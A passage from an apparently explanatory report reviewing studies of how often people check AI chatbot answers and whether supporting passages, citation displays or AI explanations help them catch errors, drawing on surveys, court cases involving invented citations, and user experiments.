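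The survey's 94.7% does not contradict the click records, because the survey asked about seven ways of verifying. The three most common were looking for more information online, reviewing the AI's sources, and seeing what other people had said online. Others included comparing chatbots and discussing the topic with a friend or relative. A person who follows one citation in a hundred answers and occasionally asks a colleague belongs among the 94.7% and also fits Pew's 1%.

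Even so, the survey probably overstates how often people check. People tend to over-report behaviour they think reflects well on them, and they may remember the answers they checked better than those they only read. The wording of the question also matters a great deal. Only 1.4% of people in this survey said they always verified, compared with 38% in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, described earlier. The two groups of participants were different, but a gap that wide suggests that people can't reliably report whether they always verify. None of these researchers compared people's answers with records of their behaviour, so the size of the exaggeration is unknown.

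Respondents' most common reason for checking was to make sure of the facts for themselves (58.5%), followed by making sure before passing the information on (52.2%). A further 38.9% said they checked when the subject was important or the stakes were high. Although 81% said they had received at least one inaccurate answer from an AI system in the previous 30 days, 95.4% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge an answer's accuracy. People with that confidence may see little need to open a source.

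On average, people rated the statement that fact-checking AI answers takes too much time at 2.92 on a five-point scale, where 3 is neutral. If effort were the main thing stopping people from checking, we would expect more agreement. However, the average may hide large differences between people, and those who seldom check have little experience of how long it takes.

In March 2025, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people in the United States, aged 16 to 29, for an hour each. All of them used AI tools every day or every week. The researchers showed them drawings of a chatbot answering a medical question on a phone, with several ways of presenting sources. Participants preferred designs with excerpts from the source, because these made checking easier and could help them spot invented information. One liked seeing "exactly which part was taken from the source". Participants also tended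 to prefer panels that unfolded within the answer over pop-ups, and wanted each source tied to a specific claim.

The same interviews give some reason to doubt that a better display would be enough to make users check. A 23-year-old participant said she would click on a source, but probably not if she were in a rush, because of the extra work. She also said that if the system was very confident, she would assume it had already double-checked the answer and she wouldn't need to. Another participant said that a link made it seem as if the system had done research. Cues meant to help these two judge an answer could instead lead them to accept it, and an excerpt might well have the same effect. All eight participants were reacting to drawings, so their preferences show which designs appealed to them but not whether they would read the excerpts in daily use.

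The 21 participants in the study by Venkit and colleagues had used the systems they were discussing, and 14 said that having to verify answers made more work for them. One said that nobody wants the step of opening the website and comparing notes, and would rather have gone to the website in the first place. This complaint is about the value of the whole product, because a generated answer saves users very little work if they have to read the source anyway.

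Another participant found the presence of a citation reassuring enough: "I'll just see that there is a source. That's it. I don't verify it." Several complaints concerned problems that a supporting passage could address. One participant wanted to know which part of a source the answer had drawn on, and said that nothing explained this. Another had never used numbered citations at work and did not understand them. That reader would fail at the first step of checking, which is recognizing what the citation is for, so a quotation beside the claim would probably help more than a faster link.

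One participant worried that with regular use they would stop looking at sources altogether. Another found that several differently numbered citations led to the same website, and regretted not having checked the previous answer too. These participants were experts whom the researchers had encouraged to click, so the times they failed to check are more informative than the times they did.

### Two court cases

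People do not always check AI-generated claims, even when the stakes are high. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided by a federal court in New York in June 2023, lawyers for an injured airline passenger had cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had searched for one of the decisions without finding it, but assumed that it was unpublished or hard to access. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it said yes. When the judge demanded copies of the decisions, the lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had written. The judge fined them $5,000.

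The lawyer's failed search was a kind of check and should have exposed the error, but he explained away the missing case because it had not occurred to him that the system could invent one. In the cost-benefit model, his p was close to zero, and making checking easier would not have raised it. Supporting text from the same system would not have helped either, since the text the lawyers gave the judge was invented too, like the citations.

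In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, decided by the High Court in London in June 2025, the claimant sought about £89 million. Of the 45 authorities cited in his case, 18 did not exist. Many of the others did not contain the words attributed to them or did not support the point they were cited for. The claimant had done the research himself, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor trusted it and did not check it. If genuine passages from the judgments had been shown beside the claims, anyone who read them could easily have seen the misquotations, but the solicitor might not have read them.

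Cases like these cannot show how often lawyers fail to check. They become public because an opponent or a judge looked up the authorities and found something wrong. Nobody hears about the errors that everyone missed, or about the invented cases that a lawyer caught before filing, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. A rise in such decisions could mean that lawyers were checking less, that more of them were using AI, or that judges were looking more closely.

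## Experiments on whether the display changes how often people look at sources

In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) changed only how a chatbot displayed its sources. They randomly assigned 372 people recruited online to one of four displays and recorded how often participants pointed at a source or opened it. The paper appeared in January 2026, so the data are probably from 2025. The chatbot used sonar-pro, a Perplexity model that searches the web before it answers.

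### Four displays of the same sources

Participants wrote a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care. A chatbot appeared on the left of the screen and an essay editor on the right. The chatbot's answers contained numbered citations, and each source also had a card showing the page's title, the website's name and a snippet of text.

The collapsible version put the cards in a list that people opened with a button above the answer. The hover card version showed a card when the pointer rested on a number. The footer version showed all the cards below the answer, and the sidebar version showed them beside it, each roughly level with its sentence. In every version, clicking a number or a card opened the source.

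| Display | Cards in view from the start | Cards close to the citation | Hovers over numbers | Hovers over cards | Sources opened | Total reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | No | No | 18.2 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 69 s |
| Hover card | No | Yes | 16.6 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 23 s |
| Footer | Yes | No | 10.1 | 26.0 | 2.2 | 41 s |
| Sidebar | Yes | Yes | 8.0 | 33.1 | 2.6 | 52 s |

These are averages per person for the whole session, during which the chatbot showed each person about 26 citations. Reading time is the time people spent in the sources they opened.

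People hovered over cards four to six times as often when the cards were always in view. Much of that gap arises because a card has to be visible before the pointer can land on it. With hover cards, people bring up a card by pointing at a number, which they did 16.6 times on average. The 6.2 hovers over the cards themselves presumably include only the times when the pointer then moved onto the card. Adding hovers over numbers and cards together gives about 24 for the collapsible list, 23 for hover cards, 36 for the footer and 41 for the sidebar. The sidebar still has the highest total, but it is less than twice the lowest.

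Even the smaller gap may not reflect a difference in how much attention participants paid to the cards. The cards filled part of the screen, so the pointer could cross one by accident as participants moved back and forth between the chat and the editor. Participants also used cards to insert citations into their essays, about three times per person with the footer and the sidebar, and each insertion put the pointer on a card. But the count also excludes anyone who read a card without pointing at it.

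The same doubt applies to what people did right after writing. Sidebar users' next recorded action was looking at a source 52% of the time, compared with 32% for people with the collapsible list. He and Liu take this as a sign that the sidebar encourages people to check as they write. They may be right, but hovers counted as looking, so a pointer that crossed a card on its way out of the editor could easily have been recorded as a look.

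### Previews instead of documents

The versions ranked differently on how often people opened sources, which is a more deliberate act than hovering. People opened sources about 4.5 times with the collapsible list and 1.2 times with hover cards. Click rates were low, at less than one per round of conversation, but the totals in the paper's table differ almost fourfold, which is far too much to put down to chance. He and Liu nevertheless describe the rates as uniform across the four versions. Individual reading times varied enormously, so a few heavy readers probably account for much of each average.

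People with the collapsible list read for longer in total because they opened more sources. Dividing reading time by the number of openings gives about 15 seconds per opening with that list and 18 to 20 seconds with the other three displays. These figures don't support He and Liu's further suggestion that people read more deeply when they have to open the list themselves.

The most likely explanation is that people read the preview instead of opening the document, because the title and snippet often tell them all they want to know. This is contrary to Google's hope that link previews will encourage clicking, but consistent with the low click count for Bing Copilot's hover card in the small study by Venkit and colleagues. Readers lose little by not opening the source if the snippet contains the sentence that supports the claim, but a snippet may only introduce the page.

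No version in the experiment gave participants only a bare link. The collapsible version came closest, because its numbers opened the source directly and had no preview, but participants could still open the cards by pressing a button. Participants also had reasons to look at sources that ordinary users don't have. They had to cite at least four different sources in their essays and, before starting, watch a video about how to find and verify sources in their version.

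### The same displays without a duty to cite

A companion experiment, *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025), gives some idea of how much those requirements mattered. It tested the same four displays on 394 people, with the same model and essay topics, and added a fifth group who saw no sources. He and Liu told participants to use credible and accurate information but set no minimum number of citations.

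Hovers over cards were similar to those in the other experiment: 26.7 with the footer, 24.0 with the sidebar, 5.2 with hover cards and 3.8 with the collapsible list. Participants clicked on sources far less often. Those with the collapsible list averaged 0.85 clicks in the whole session, those with hover cards averaged 0.32, and most participants did not click on any source.

The collapsible list again drew the most clicks and the hover card the fewest, so the earlier result is less likely to be a fluke. But if both papers count clicks the same way, people opened sources four or five times as often when they had to cite some and had watched the video, a bigger difference than between the most and least clicked displays in either experiment. The comparison is rough because people weren't randomly assigned between the two experiments, but it suggests that having a reason to look at sources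 matters at least as much as the display.

Requiring people to include citations multiplied the number of times they opened sources, but barely changed how often they hovered over the cards in the footer. This is what one would expect if those hovers depended mainly on where the cards were.

### Essays, trust and agreement

He and Liu also had an AI model, GPT-5.1, grade the essays from the 2026 experiment on six thinking skills, such as combining several sources and weighing the strength of evidence. Sidebar users scored lower than people with the collapsible list when the chatbot had shown few citations, but higher when it had shown many. In the paper's statistical model, the two groups' overall scores are equal at roughly 18 citations, and the average sidebar user saw 27. With hover cards, only a few scores rose in this way as citations increased, notably the one for evaluating evidence.

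He and Liu propose that the sidebar works as an external memory, saving people the effort of keeping track of sources in a long chat. This is plausible, but they did not control the number of citations. People who asked more questions, or different kinds of questions, saw more citations, and these people may write differently anyway. He and Liu also tested many combinations of display and skill, so some of the significant results may be due to chance. Essay quality is also weak evidence of checking, since the people who opened the most sources, those with the collapsible list, did not write the best essays.

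The displays did not significantly change how much people trusted the chatbot, how transparent they found it, or how confident they were in their essays. He and Liu conclude that designers have a "safe zone" in which they can make people work a little harder without losing their trust. This conclusion is somewhat too strong, because the experiment had just over 90 people per group and could easily have missed a modest effect.

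In the companion experiment, people who had the sidebar moved further towards agreeing with the policy proposal they were writing about than people who saw no sources. He and Liu suggest that sources constantly in view may make an answer more persuasive, which would be a concern for anyone who hopes that more visible sources will make readers more critical. This shift was also one significant result among many tests, but if it holds up, visible sources can change minds even when hardly anyone opens them.

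### People who click whatever the layout

If the reason for looking matters so much, the same few people may do most of the looking whatever the display. *Will Gen Z users look for evidence to verify QA System-generated answers?* (Gayen, Demner-Fushman and Gupta, 2025), a pilot study, suggests this. Eight summer interns received eight health scenarios, each with a question and an answer. The researchers wrote the answers from reliable sources, without using an AI system. The interns read each answer, looked at as much of the evidence as they wanted, and then chose what to do, such as whether to rest a sore elbow or ask a doctor about an injection. The paper came out in May 2025, so the sessions probably took place in the summer of 2024.

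The eight layouts combined three choices: links after each sentence or at the end of the answer, links with or without icons, and pictures in a row or a column. Every intern saw every layout once.

Three interns followed links consistently, and the other five rarely did in any layout. One person made 67 of the 109 link clicks. Another clicked 19 times in the first scenario and never again. Across the group, 49 clicks came in the first scenario and none in the last, which looks like fading interest if everyone took the scenarios in numbered order.

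In a survey at the end, only the three interns who had followed the links said they did not trust the answers. Distrust may have made them check, but, as in the study by Yazan and colleagues, they were asked about trust only afterwards. Going by the click counts, these three also made better decisions, each choosing the best option in five of the eight scenarios, while the other five interns averaged 3.2.

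Eight people are far too few to show that layout makes no difference, especially when one of them did most of the clicking. The study also compared only places to put a link, so it can't show whether the interns who ignored the links would have read a supporting sentence printed beside the answer.

### Colour cues on quotations

A display can also give people a reason to look at sources by marking the claims that most need checking. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, tested this in October and November 2025 with 26 creative professionals, including journalists, filmmakers and game designers. Participants developed story ideas about climate change with an assistant that ran on the open model GPT-OSS-120b and drew on 162 research documents. Its answers quoted the documents and included numbered citations that opened them.

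Each participant worked for 20 minutes with a plain version and 20 minutes with a version that underlined the quotations in colour. Software compared each quotation with the source text and underlined close matches in green, partial matches in yellow and poor matches in red. Clicking an underlined quotation opened the document at the right place.

| Average per person | Plain quotations | Coloured quotations |
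|---|---|---|
| Hovers over citations or underlines | 3.5 | 21.4 |
| Source documents opened | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Time with documents open | 105 s | 192 s |

The large rise in hovers came from the underlines, which did not exist in the plain version and accounted for about 95% of hovers in the coloured one. Hovers over the numbered citations fell from 3.5 per person to a little over one. The number of people who opened at least one document rose from 11 to 17, but the increases in documents opened and in time spent were small enough that they could be due to chance. The clearest change was in visits of under 30 seconds, which rose from 0.35 to 1.31 per person, as would be expected if people were jumping to a quotation, glancing at it and going back.

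A more telling result is that people hovered more often over poorly matching quotations. Among the 18 people who hovered over both kinds, each poorly matching quotation drew about 3.2 hovers, compared with 0.9 for each closely matching one. In the cost-benefit model, a red line raises a reader's estimate of p for one quotation, so checking it becomes worthwhile even though the effort is the same. None of the displays that He and Liu tested could do this, because they treated all claims alike.

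The warnings were mostly right. Xu and colleagues checked all 84 quotations underlined in yellow or red and found that 79 were wrong, including 37 the model had made up and 36 it had attributed to the wrong source. They did not report a similar review of the 1,256 green ones, so nobody knows how many errors a reader would miss by trusting green. A quotation can also match its source exactly without supporting the sentence around it.

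Participants trusted the coloured version more, with an average of 5.1 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.6, but they did not find it easier to verify things. The coloured version added both the colours and the jump to the exact passage, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The underlines may have made people look because they were useful or because they were new, and a 20-minute session is too short to tell which.

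### Evidence in the same window

The highest rate of looking at sources in any of these experiments comes from *Show me the evidence* (2026), in which Warren, Shklovski and colleagues asked 208 people to assess eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, participants saw a verdict from an AI system, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, its percentage certainty, and two closed boxes. Clicking a box revealed a document that the system had used, without sending participants to another page. The data are probably from 2025. In *When Should I Trust This?*, a later paper from the same research group, Warren and colleagues cite the experiment as a sign that people engage more with sources in dropdowns.

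Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both boxes for every claim, and only three never opened any. Warren and colleagues contrast this with earlier experiments in which people clicked on links between 10% and 28% of the time. One reason they give for the difference is that the evidence appeared within the task. Opening a box takes one click, as does following a link, so if the display did cause the difference, the click itself cannot have been the main obstacle. The boxes saved participants from having to go to another site and search for the relevant text.

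But the experiment had no group with links, and its participants had unusually good reasons to look at the evidence. Their task was to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. The verdict was wrong for half the claims, and for half of them the system reported a certainty below 50%. Each claim had only two boxes, and participants had little else to do. In pilot sessions, people had focused so much on the evidence that they ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the task and added a time limit to draw attention back to the AI. Even in the final version, people accepted 36% of the wrong verdicts, so opening the evidence did not always mean checking it well.

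Some participants in the experiment also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the system's uncertainty, which quoted or summarised the evidence. Of those without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one. Some participants used the explanation as a substitute for opening documents, as with He and Liu's hover cards, but here an AI system wrote most of the text they saw. People who trusted the system more also reported using the evidence less.

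A small study with real products suggests that people often don't open the evidence even when asked to judge an AI's accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates use nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, and evaluate the accuracy of each answer. The researchers did not mention the references. Rates of hovering and clicking stayed below 25% for every assistant. ChatGPT, tested in its mid-2025 versions, had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovers and 12% for clicks.

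These students and the fact-checkers were both supposed to be judging accuracy, but their tasks differed in other ways that make the dropdown's apparent advantage uncertain. Some assistants gave around ten references per answer, and opening ten pages is much more work than opening two boxes. The students also saw fluent answers to questions such as why leaves change colour, with no low certainty score to make them suspicious. The differences between the nine assistants can't be attributed to their displays either, because their answers and references also differed.

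### The missing comparison

*Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly comparing passages with links. Its prototype lets a reader click on a sentence in an AI answer, see the separate claims in it, and unfold excerpts from scientific papers that support or contradict each claim. Another click opens the paper at the excerpt. Fifteen students, mostly doctoral and medical, each spent ten minutes examining one claim with the prototype and ten minutes examining another with ordinary citations plus ChatDOC, a tool for asking questions about papers.

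All 15 students used the prototype to view supporting excerpts. With the ordinary citations, they mostly skipped the links in the answer and went straight to ChatDOC. Afterwards, the students rewrote each claim from memory to fit the evidence. A grader who did not know which tool they had used gave the rewrites an average score of 4.0 after the prototype and 2.9 after the other tools. The students also recognised more of the evidence after using the prototype, but the researchers had picked the test items by going through the prototype, which favoured that tool.

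So people who have to examine a claim understand the evidence better when they are shown the relevant excerpts. The result doesn't show how much the excerpts contributed, because the prototype also split up the claims, sorted the evidence and explained it. The other condition included ChatDOC, so the students never had to choose between opening a link and giving up.

None of these experiments randomly assigns people to see either a bare link or the supporting passage for the same claims, while leaving both groups free to ignore what they are shown. A company with a popular assistant could run that test on its own users fairly easily, and may have done so without publishing the result. Measuring how often people look would be harder. Logs don't show whether someone reads a passage that is always in view, and hiding the passage behind a click adds back some of the effort that displaying it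 was meant to remove. Ouyang and Narechania suggest eye tracking, which would record reading in both groups but would also remind people that someone was watching.

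## Experiments on whether supporting passages help people catch errors

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, tested how well people judge claims after looking at the evidence. They gave 162 US adults answers with known errors and counted only participants who opened the supporting material. The experiment compared a whole document with a few supporting passages, which is close to comparing a link alone with evidence shown beside the claim.

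### Whole articles, passages and AI explanations

Participants checked facts that GPT-OSS:20B, an open model from OpenAI, had taken from three news articles about threatened animals. Each article came with five answers, which covered where the study took place, what digital technology it used, what threatened the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. The paper appeared in March 2026, so the sessions probably took place in late 2025 or early 2026.

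All 15 of the model's original answers were right, so Irons and colleagues also had it write plausible wrong ones. About 30% of the answers each participant saw were wrong. Many of these errors were large. One wrong answer placed a Scottish study of a rare bird in Alberta, Canada, and another replaced the study's motion-activated cameras with drones.

Participants clicked a button beside an answer to open the supporting material in a side panel. A third got the whole article, which they could search. Another third got only the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the rest got only an explanation from the AI model.

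| Average per group | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer (correct judgements only) | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted (about 70% were right) | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, though only narrowly. But the groups made very different mistakes, as the last two rows show. These rows follow from the two above them if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Accuracy and acceptance both count the right answers that people accepted, so subtracting acceptance from accuracy leaves the errors caught minus the errors missed:

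share of errors caught = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6

Out of 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, people with explanations missed about 18 errors and rejected only one right answer. People with passages missed about six errors and rejected 11 right answers. Those with the whole article missed eight and rejected six. The overall scores look alike because the total mistakes are similar, at 19, 17 and 14. Someone who accepted every answer without reading would score 70%, so people can score well while checking poorly.

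Irons and colleagues confirmed in their own analysis of the wrong answers that people caught significantly fewer errors with explanations than with either of the other materials. People with explanations missed more than half the errors, but all three groups were about equally confident in their judgements.

Overall accuracy becomes even more misleading when errors are rare. If only 5% of answers were wrong and people judged them the same way, accuracy would be about 95% with explanations, 90% with whole articles and 84% with passages. Explanations would score highest even though people using them missed six errors in ten. People using passages would catch 40 of the 50 errors in a thousand answers, but reject about 150 correct ones. In practice they would probably become less suspicious once they noticed how few answers were wrong.

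The same problem affects an estimate in *HoT* (2025), which tests highlights that link facts in a question to the places where the AI's answer uses them. It estimates that highlighting makes people's verification 3.33 percentage points more accurate on average. The estimate weights people's accuracy on right and wrong answers according to how often the AI was right, which was at least 80% of the time on most tests. Highlights could therefore produce such a gain merely by making people more likely to accept any answer.

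Irons and colleagues prompted the model that wrote the AI explanations to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The model sometimes pointed out the error anyway. Explanations from a model told to look for errors might well help people catch more than 41% of them. The prompt doesn't affect the comparison between articles and passages.

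### Only people who looked

Irons and colleagues excluded work in which people seemed not to have used the supporting material. Participants in the whole-article group had to open the article at least once. Those in the other two groups had to open the material for at least four of the five answers. The researchers also excluded any article on which a participant spent less than 30 seconds, and replaced participants who had two or more articles excluded in this way.

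The results therefore measure how well the evidence works for people who look at it, not how many people would look. Outside the laboratory, how many people look may matter more. As an invented example, if 5% of readers open a bare link, 40% read a displayed passage, and those who don't look catch nothing, then at the experiment's catch rates readers would find about 4% of errors with the link and 32% with the passage. Nearly all of that difference comes from how many readers look, because the catch rates are only seven percentage points apart.

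The exclusion rules may also have favoured passages slightly. Opening the material for four answers out of five takes more persistence than opening one article, so the people who remained in the passage group may have been more diligent.

### Answers that draw on several parts of a text

Passages did less well when an answer drew on several parts of the article. Irons and colleagues separated simple answers, such as the study's location, from "synthesized" ones, which were lists or summaries. For simple answers, the type of supporting material made no clear difference to accuracy. Synthesized answers were harder for everyone to judge, and people judged them significantly more accurately with the whole article than with an explanation. People were also more accurate with the article than with passages, but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

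People with passages also accepted fewer synthesized answers than people with the whole article. Irons and colleagues suggest that people tended to reject an answer when the passages did not contain enough to confirm it. This is consistent with the passage group rejecting 16% of correct answers overall. For example, an accurate summary of threats to an animal may include one that none of the three paragraphs mentions.

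The paper describes this part of the analysis as exploratory, and the simple and synthesized answers came from only five types of question. Still, the pattern matters for AI research reports, whose most important sentences are often summaries.

### The time it takes to check sixty claims

At the average speeds in the experiment, checking a report with 60 claims would take about 46 minutes with whole articles (60 × 45.8 seconds), 33 minutes with passages and 25 minutes with explanations. Passages would save a useful 13 minutes, or 28% of the time, but half an hour of checking is still a lot of work.

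The experiment may understate how long it takes to check answers against documents, because participants used each short article to check five answers. A participant who read the article for the first answer could judge the next four partly from memory. At 45.8 seconds each, five answers took about 229 seconds. Suppose that participants spent 100 of those seconds reading the article and the rest judging the answers, at about 26 seconds each (the split is invented). If every claim in a report cited a different document, each claim would take about 126 seconds to check, and all 60 would take just over two hours.

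Real reports often cite the same source several times, so the true figure would usually be lower. On the other hand, the articles were written for the general public and opened in a panel beside the answers, while linked documents can be much longer and slower to reach. Three paragraphs take the same time to read however long the document is, so passages should save more time as documents get longer.

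Reading many passages can also be slow. In an experiment described below, people given ten Wikipedia paragraphs per claim took an average of two and a half minutes to judge each claim.

### Answers that stay close to their sources

The wording of an answer also affects checking time. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) had 31 online workers judge answers to 480 questions, including real Google searches, medical questions and questions that require facts from several sources. The answers ranged from plain excerpts to freely worded summaries. Most came from GPT-4, and the researchers collected others from Gemini in August and September 2024.

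| Form of answer | What it does with the source | Average length | Sentences without full citation support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpts | Lists extracts of about 1,000 characters | 236 words | n/a |
| Quotations | Joins word-for-word quotations into one answer | 57 words | 10% |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the quotations but keeps all their content | 60 words | 11% |
| Condensed answer | Shortens them and draws conclusions, but adds no claims | 33 words | 15% |
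| Free answer | May add claims of its own | 38 words | 24% |
| GPT-4 with sources found afterwards | Answers from training; software then looks for support | 34 words | 57% |
| Google Gemini | Gives links from its double-check function | 48 words | 83% |

Worledge and colleagues timed workers as they decided whether the cited text supported everything in a sentence. The workers took over 40% longer with a paraphrased sentence than with a quotation, and up to three times as long with the most freely written answers. In every form built from quotations, the citations pointed to short pieces of text, so long documents can't explain the increase. When an answer rewords its source, the reader has to work out whether the two still mean the same thing. Freely written answers also tended to have more citations per sentence, so workers had more text to compare.

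These times are per sentence. The difference is smaller for a whole answer, because a condensed answer is about 40% shorter than one made of quotations and so has fewer sentences to check. Most of Gemini's unsupported sentences had no citation, which a reader can notice quickly.

Answers made of quotations were easier to verify but less useful. For a question about whether the directors of two films came from the same country, the quoted answer gave both nationalities but did not include the word "no". Quotations about the structure of a church did not help the third-grader they were meant for. Worledge and colleagues report that perceived usefulness was as much as 200% higher for freely written answers than for excerpts. The size of that difference is hard to interpret because workers rated usefulness from 1 to 3, so a 200% increase means going from the lowest possible score to the highest.

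Inline evidence avoids part of this trade-off because the answer can be short and plainly worded. But the workers' times suggest that comparing the answer with the quotation takes a substantial part of the effort. Worledge and colleagues did not test whether citations help people detect invented content, and they warn that users may not examine citations thoroughly when verification is slow.

An earlier experiment, in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, November 2023), did test error detection. The paper presented SymGen, a method in which the model writes a reference to a cell of a data table wherever it would otherwise write a number. Software then fills in the numbers, and readers can hover over a number to see where it came from. Sixty people each checked four basketball reports by GPT-4, two with these references and two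 without, against tables of match statistics.

People took 20% less time on average when they had the references, but they were no better at finding errors. They also found the task 14% easier and were 5% more confident in their answers. Both this experiment and the one by Irons and colleagues suggest that pointing people to the evidence mainly saves them time when they are already checking.

The errors in the basketball reports were harder to find than those in the animal articles. The researchers had replaced one reference with one to a different cell whose value was within two of the original. If the hover display followed the replacement, the number in the sentence would still have matched the cell it pointed to, and a reader could have caught the error only by noticing that the cell held, say, rebounds instead of assists. SymGen's evidence was a table, so the result may not carry over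 to prose passages.

### Passages and explanations in other experiments

The weakness of AI explanations was already visible in 2023. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them false, taken from a game in which people write statements meant to fool others. Some participants saw only the claim. Others also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, or an explanation that ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) had written from the same paragraphs.

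| Share of claims judged correctly | Claim only | Ten passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 59% | 73% | 74% |
| When the explanation reached the right verdict | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| When the explanation reached the wrong verdict | 49% | 54% | 35% |

People were again nearly equally accurate overall with passages and with explanations, and they were much faster with explanations, taking about one minute per claim. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than guessing. Many said the explanations looked convincing, especially when they quoted from the passages, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. A quotation inside an AI's argument can therefore mislead people in a way that a separate passage may not.

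Passages did not help much on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong. People who read them were right 54% of the time, compared with 49% for people who saw only the claim. ChatGPT had worked from the same passages, so the passages for these claims were probably incomplete or confusing. Their main advantage here was that they did not push people towards the wrong verdict. Each group had only 16 people, so differences of a few points are uncertain.

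Si and colleagues tried two remedies. One group saw ChatGPT's arguments both for and against each claim, and another saw an explanation that cited the ten passages shown alongside it. Both made people less likely to follow a wrong explanation, but neither led to better overall accuracy than the passages alone. This is disappointing for the version with citations, which is fairly close to what an AI assistant with inline evidence provides.

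In *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2024), crowd workers judging whether statements were true also followed wrong verdicts from language models, although they felt less confident when they did so. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones.

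A small study, *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses* (Huang and Hong, 2025), points the other way. Fifteen people, mostly from computing subjects, judged 30 ChatGPT-3.5 answers about Alzheimer's disease using only their own knowledge, then judged the same answers again with ten Google results beside each one. With the search results, the time per answer rose from 38.7 to 82.0 seconds. The share of right answers that people recognised rose from 70% to 77%, but the average number of wrong answers they accepted also rose, from 1.0 to 1.47.

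Only two of the 30 answers were wrong, so that second increase is based on very little data. It also came largely from people who had been unsure, because Huang and Hong counted "I'm not sure" as a rejection, and only three first-round judgements on the two wrong answers were outright rejections. The search results seem to have given hesitant people enough confidence to accept an answer. For one of the errors, that shaking is common in Alzheimer's disease, the results mentioned Parkinson's disease but did not explain the difference. Related text can therefore reassure readers, just as supporting text can, even when it doesn't settle the question.

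The participants who opened more links rejected more of the wrong answers. Opening links may have helped them, or the more sceptical people may have opened more links.

### What excerpts leave out

One objection to inline passages is that they take a claim out of context. An excerpt may leave out text that supports the claim, so that a reader rejects something true, or text that qualifies it, so that a reader accepts something false or misleading.

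There is good evidence that supporting passages can omit text needed to check a claim. Si and colleagues chose claims that needed at least two sentences from Wikipedia to verify. For 18.5% of them, the ten retrieved paragraphs (averaging 188 words each, or nearly 1,900 in total) did not contain all the necessary evidence. Irons and colleagues cite an earlier study, by Butcher and others, in which people who extracted information from excerpts worked faster than people who searched the full text but missed more of the key information. Missing text probably also explains why participants in Irons and colleagues' own experiment rejected some right answers.

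There is less evidence on missing qualifications, and it looks more reassuring. Worledge and colleagues examined the citation errors in their quoted answers and found only three quotations taken out of context among 1,383 citations. One was the sentence "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right", which the source had listed in a multiple-choice question as a statement for students to assess. The answer presented it as fact, and a reader who saw only the quotation could not have known that it came from a question.

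Three in 1,383 is a very low rate, but it may be an underestimate. The citations in these answers showed each quotation within an extract of about 1,000 characters, so the workers could easily have missed a qualification several pages later. GPT-4 had also written these answers from the quotations. Software that looks for a supporting passage after the answer is written may be more likely to find a sentence that fits the claim only out of context. About five of the 193 sampled citations that software had added to GPT-4's answers afterwards had this fault.

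People caught at least as many errors with passages as with whole articles, which is also evidence against the objection, but limited evidence. The wrong answers in that experiment contradicted the articles or had no basis in them. None relied on a true sentence whose meaning changed in light of later paragraphs. A fairer test would include claims that match their passage but are shown to be wrong by the rest of the document.

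Designers can reduce the problem by showing more text around the quotation or linking it to its place in the document. The passage group in the experiment by Irons and colleagues had no such link. If participants in that group had opened the article for each of the 35% of answers they rejected, and spent the usual 45.8 seconds on it, their average time per answer would have risen from 33 to 49 seconds, slightly longer than with the article alone. The real increase would probably be smaller, because they could have used the passages to find the right part of the article, and fewer answers would need a second check if errors were rarer.

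If people opened the document after rejecting an answer, they would come to accept many of the right answers they had rejected for lack of evidence. This would not help the Aldmoor reader whose quotation stops before the hosepipe ban, because that reader accepts the claim and so would not open the document.

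## How supporting passages are selected and how often they support the claim

Whether the Aldmoor reader sees the hosepipe ban depends on how the assistant picks the passage. It can do this after writing the answer, during writing, or beforehand, and each order tends to cause different mistakes. Suppose four sentences in the invented report are relevant to the claim "Smart meters cut household water use in Aldmoor by 18%."

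| Page | Sentence | Similarity to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | In 2020 the company forecast that smart meters would cut household water use in Aldmoor by 18%. | 0.63 |
| 23 | Household use fell by 18% between 2021 and 2023. | 0.27 |
| 23 | In those years the company fitted smart meters and banned hosepipes for two summers. | 0.14 |
| 31 | Streets still without meters saw a fall of 15%. | 0.06 |

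The sentence on page 31 shows that the claim is wrong. Use fell almost as much in streets without meters, so the meters can explain only a small part of the 18% drop.

### Searching for text that resembles the claim

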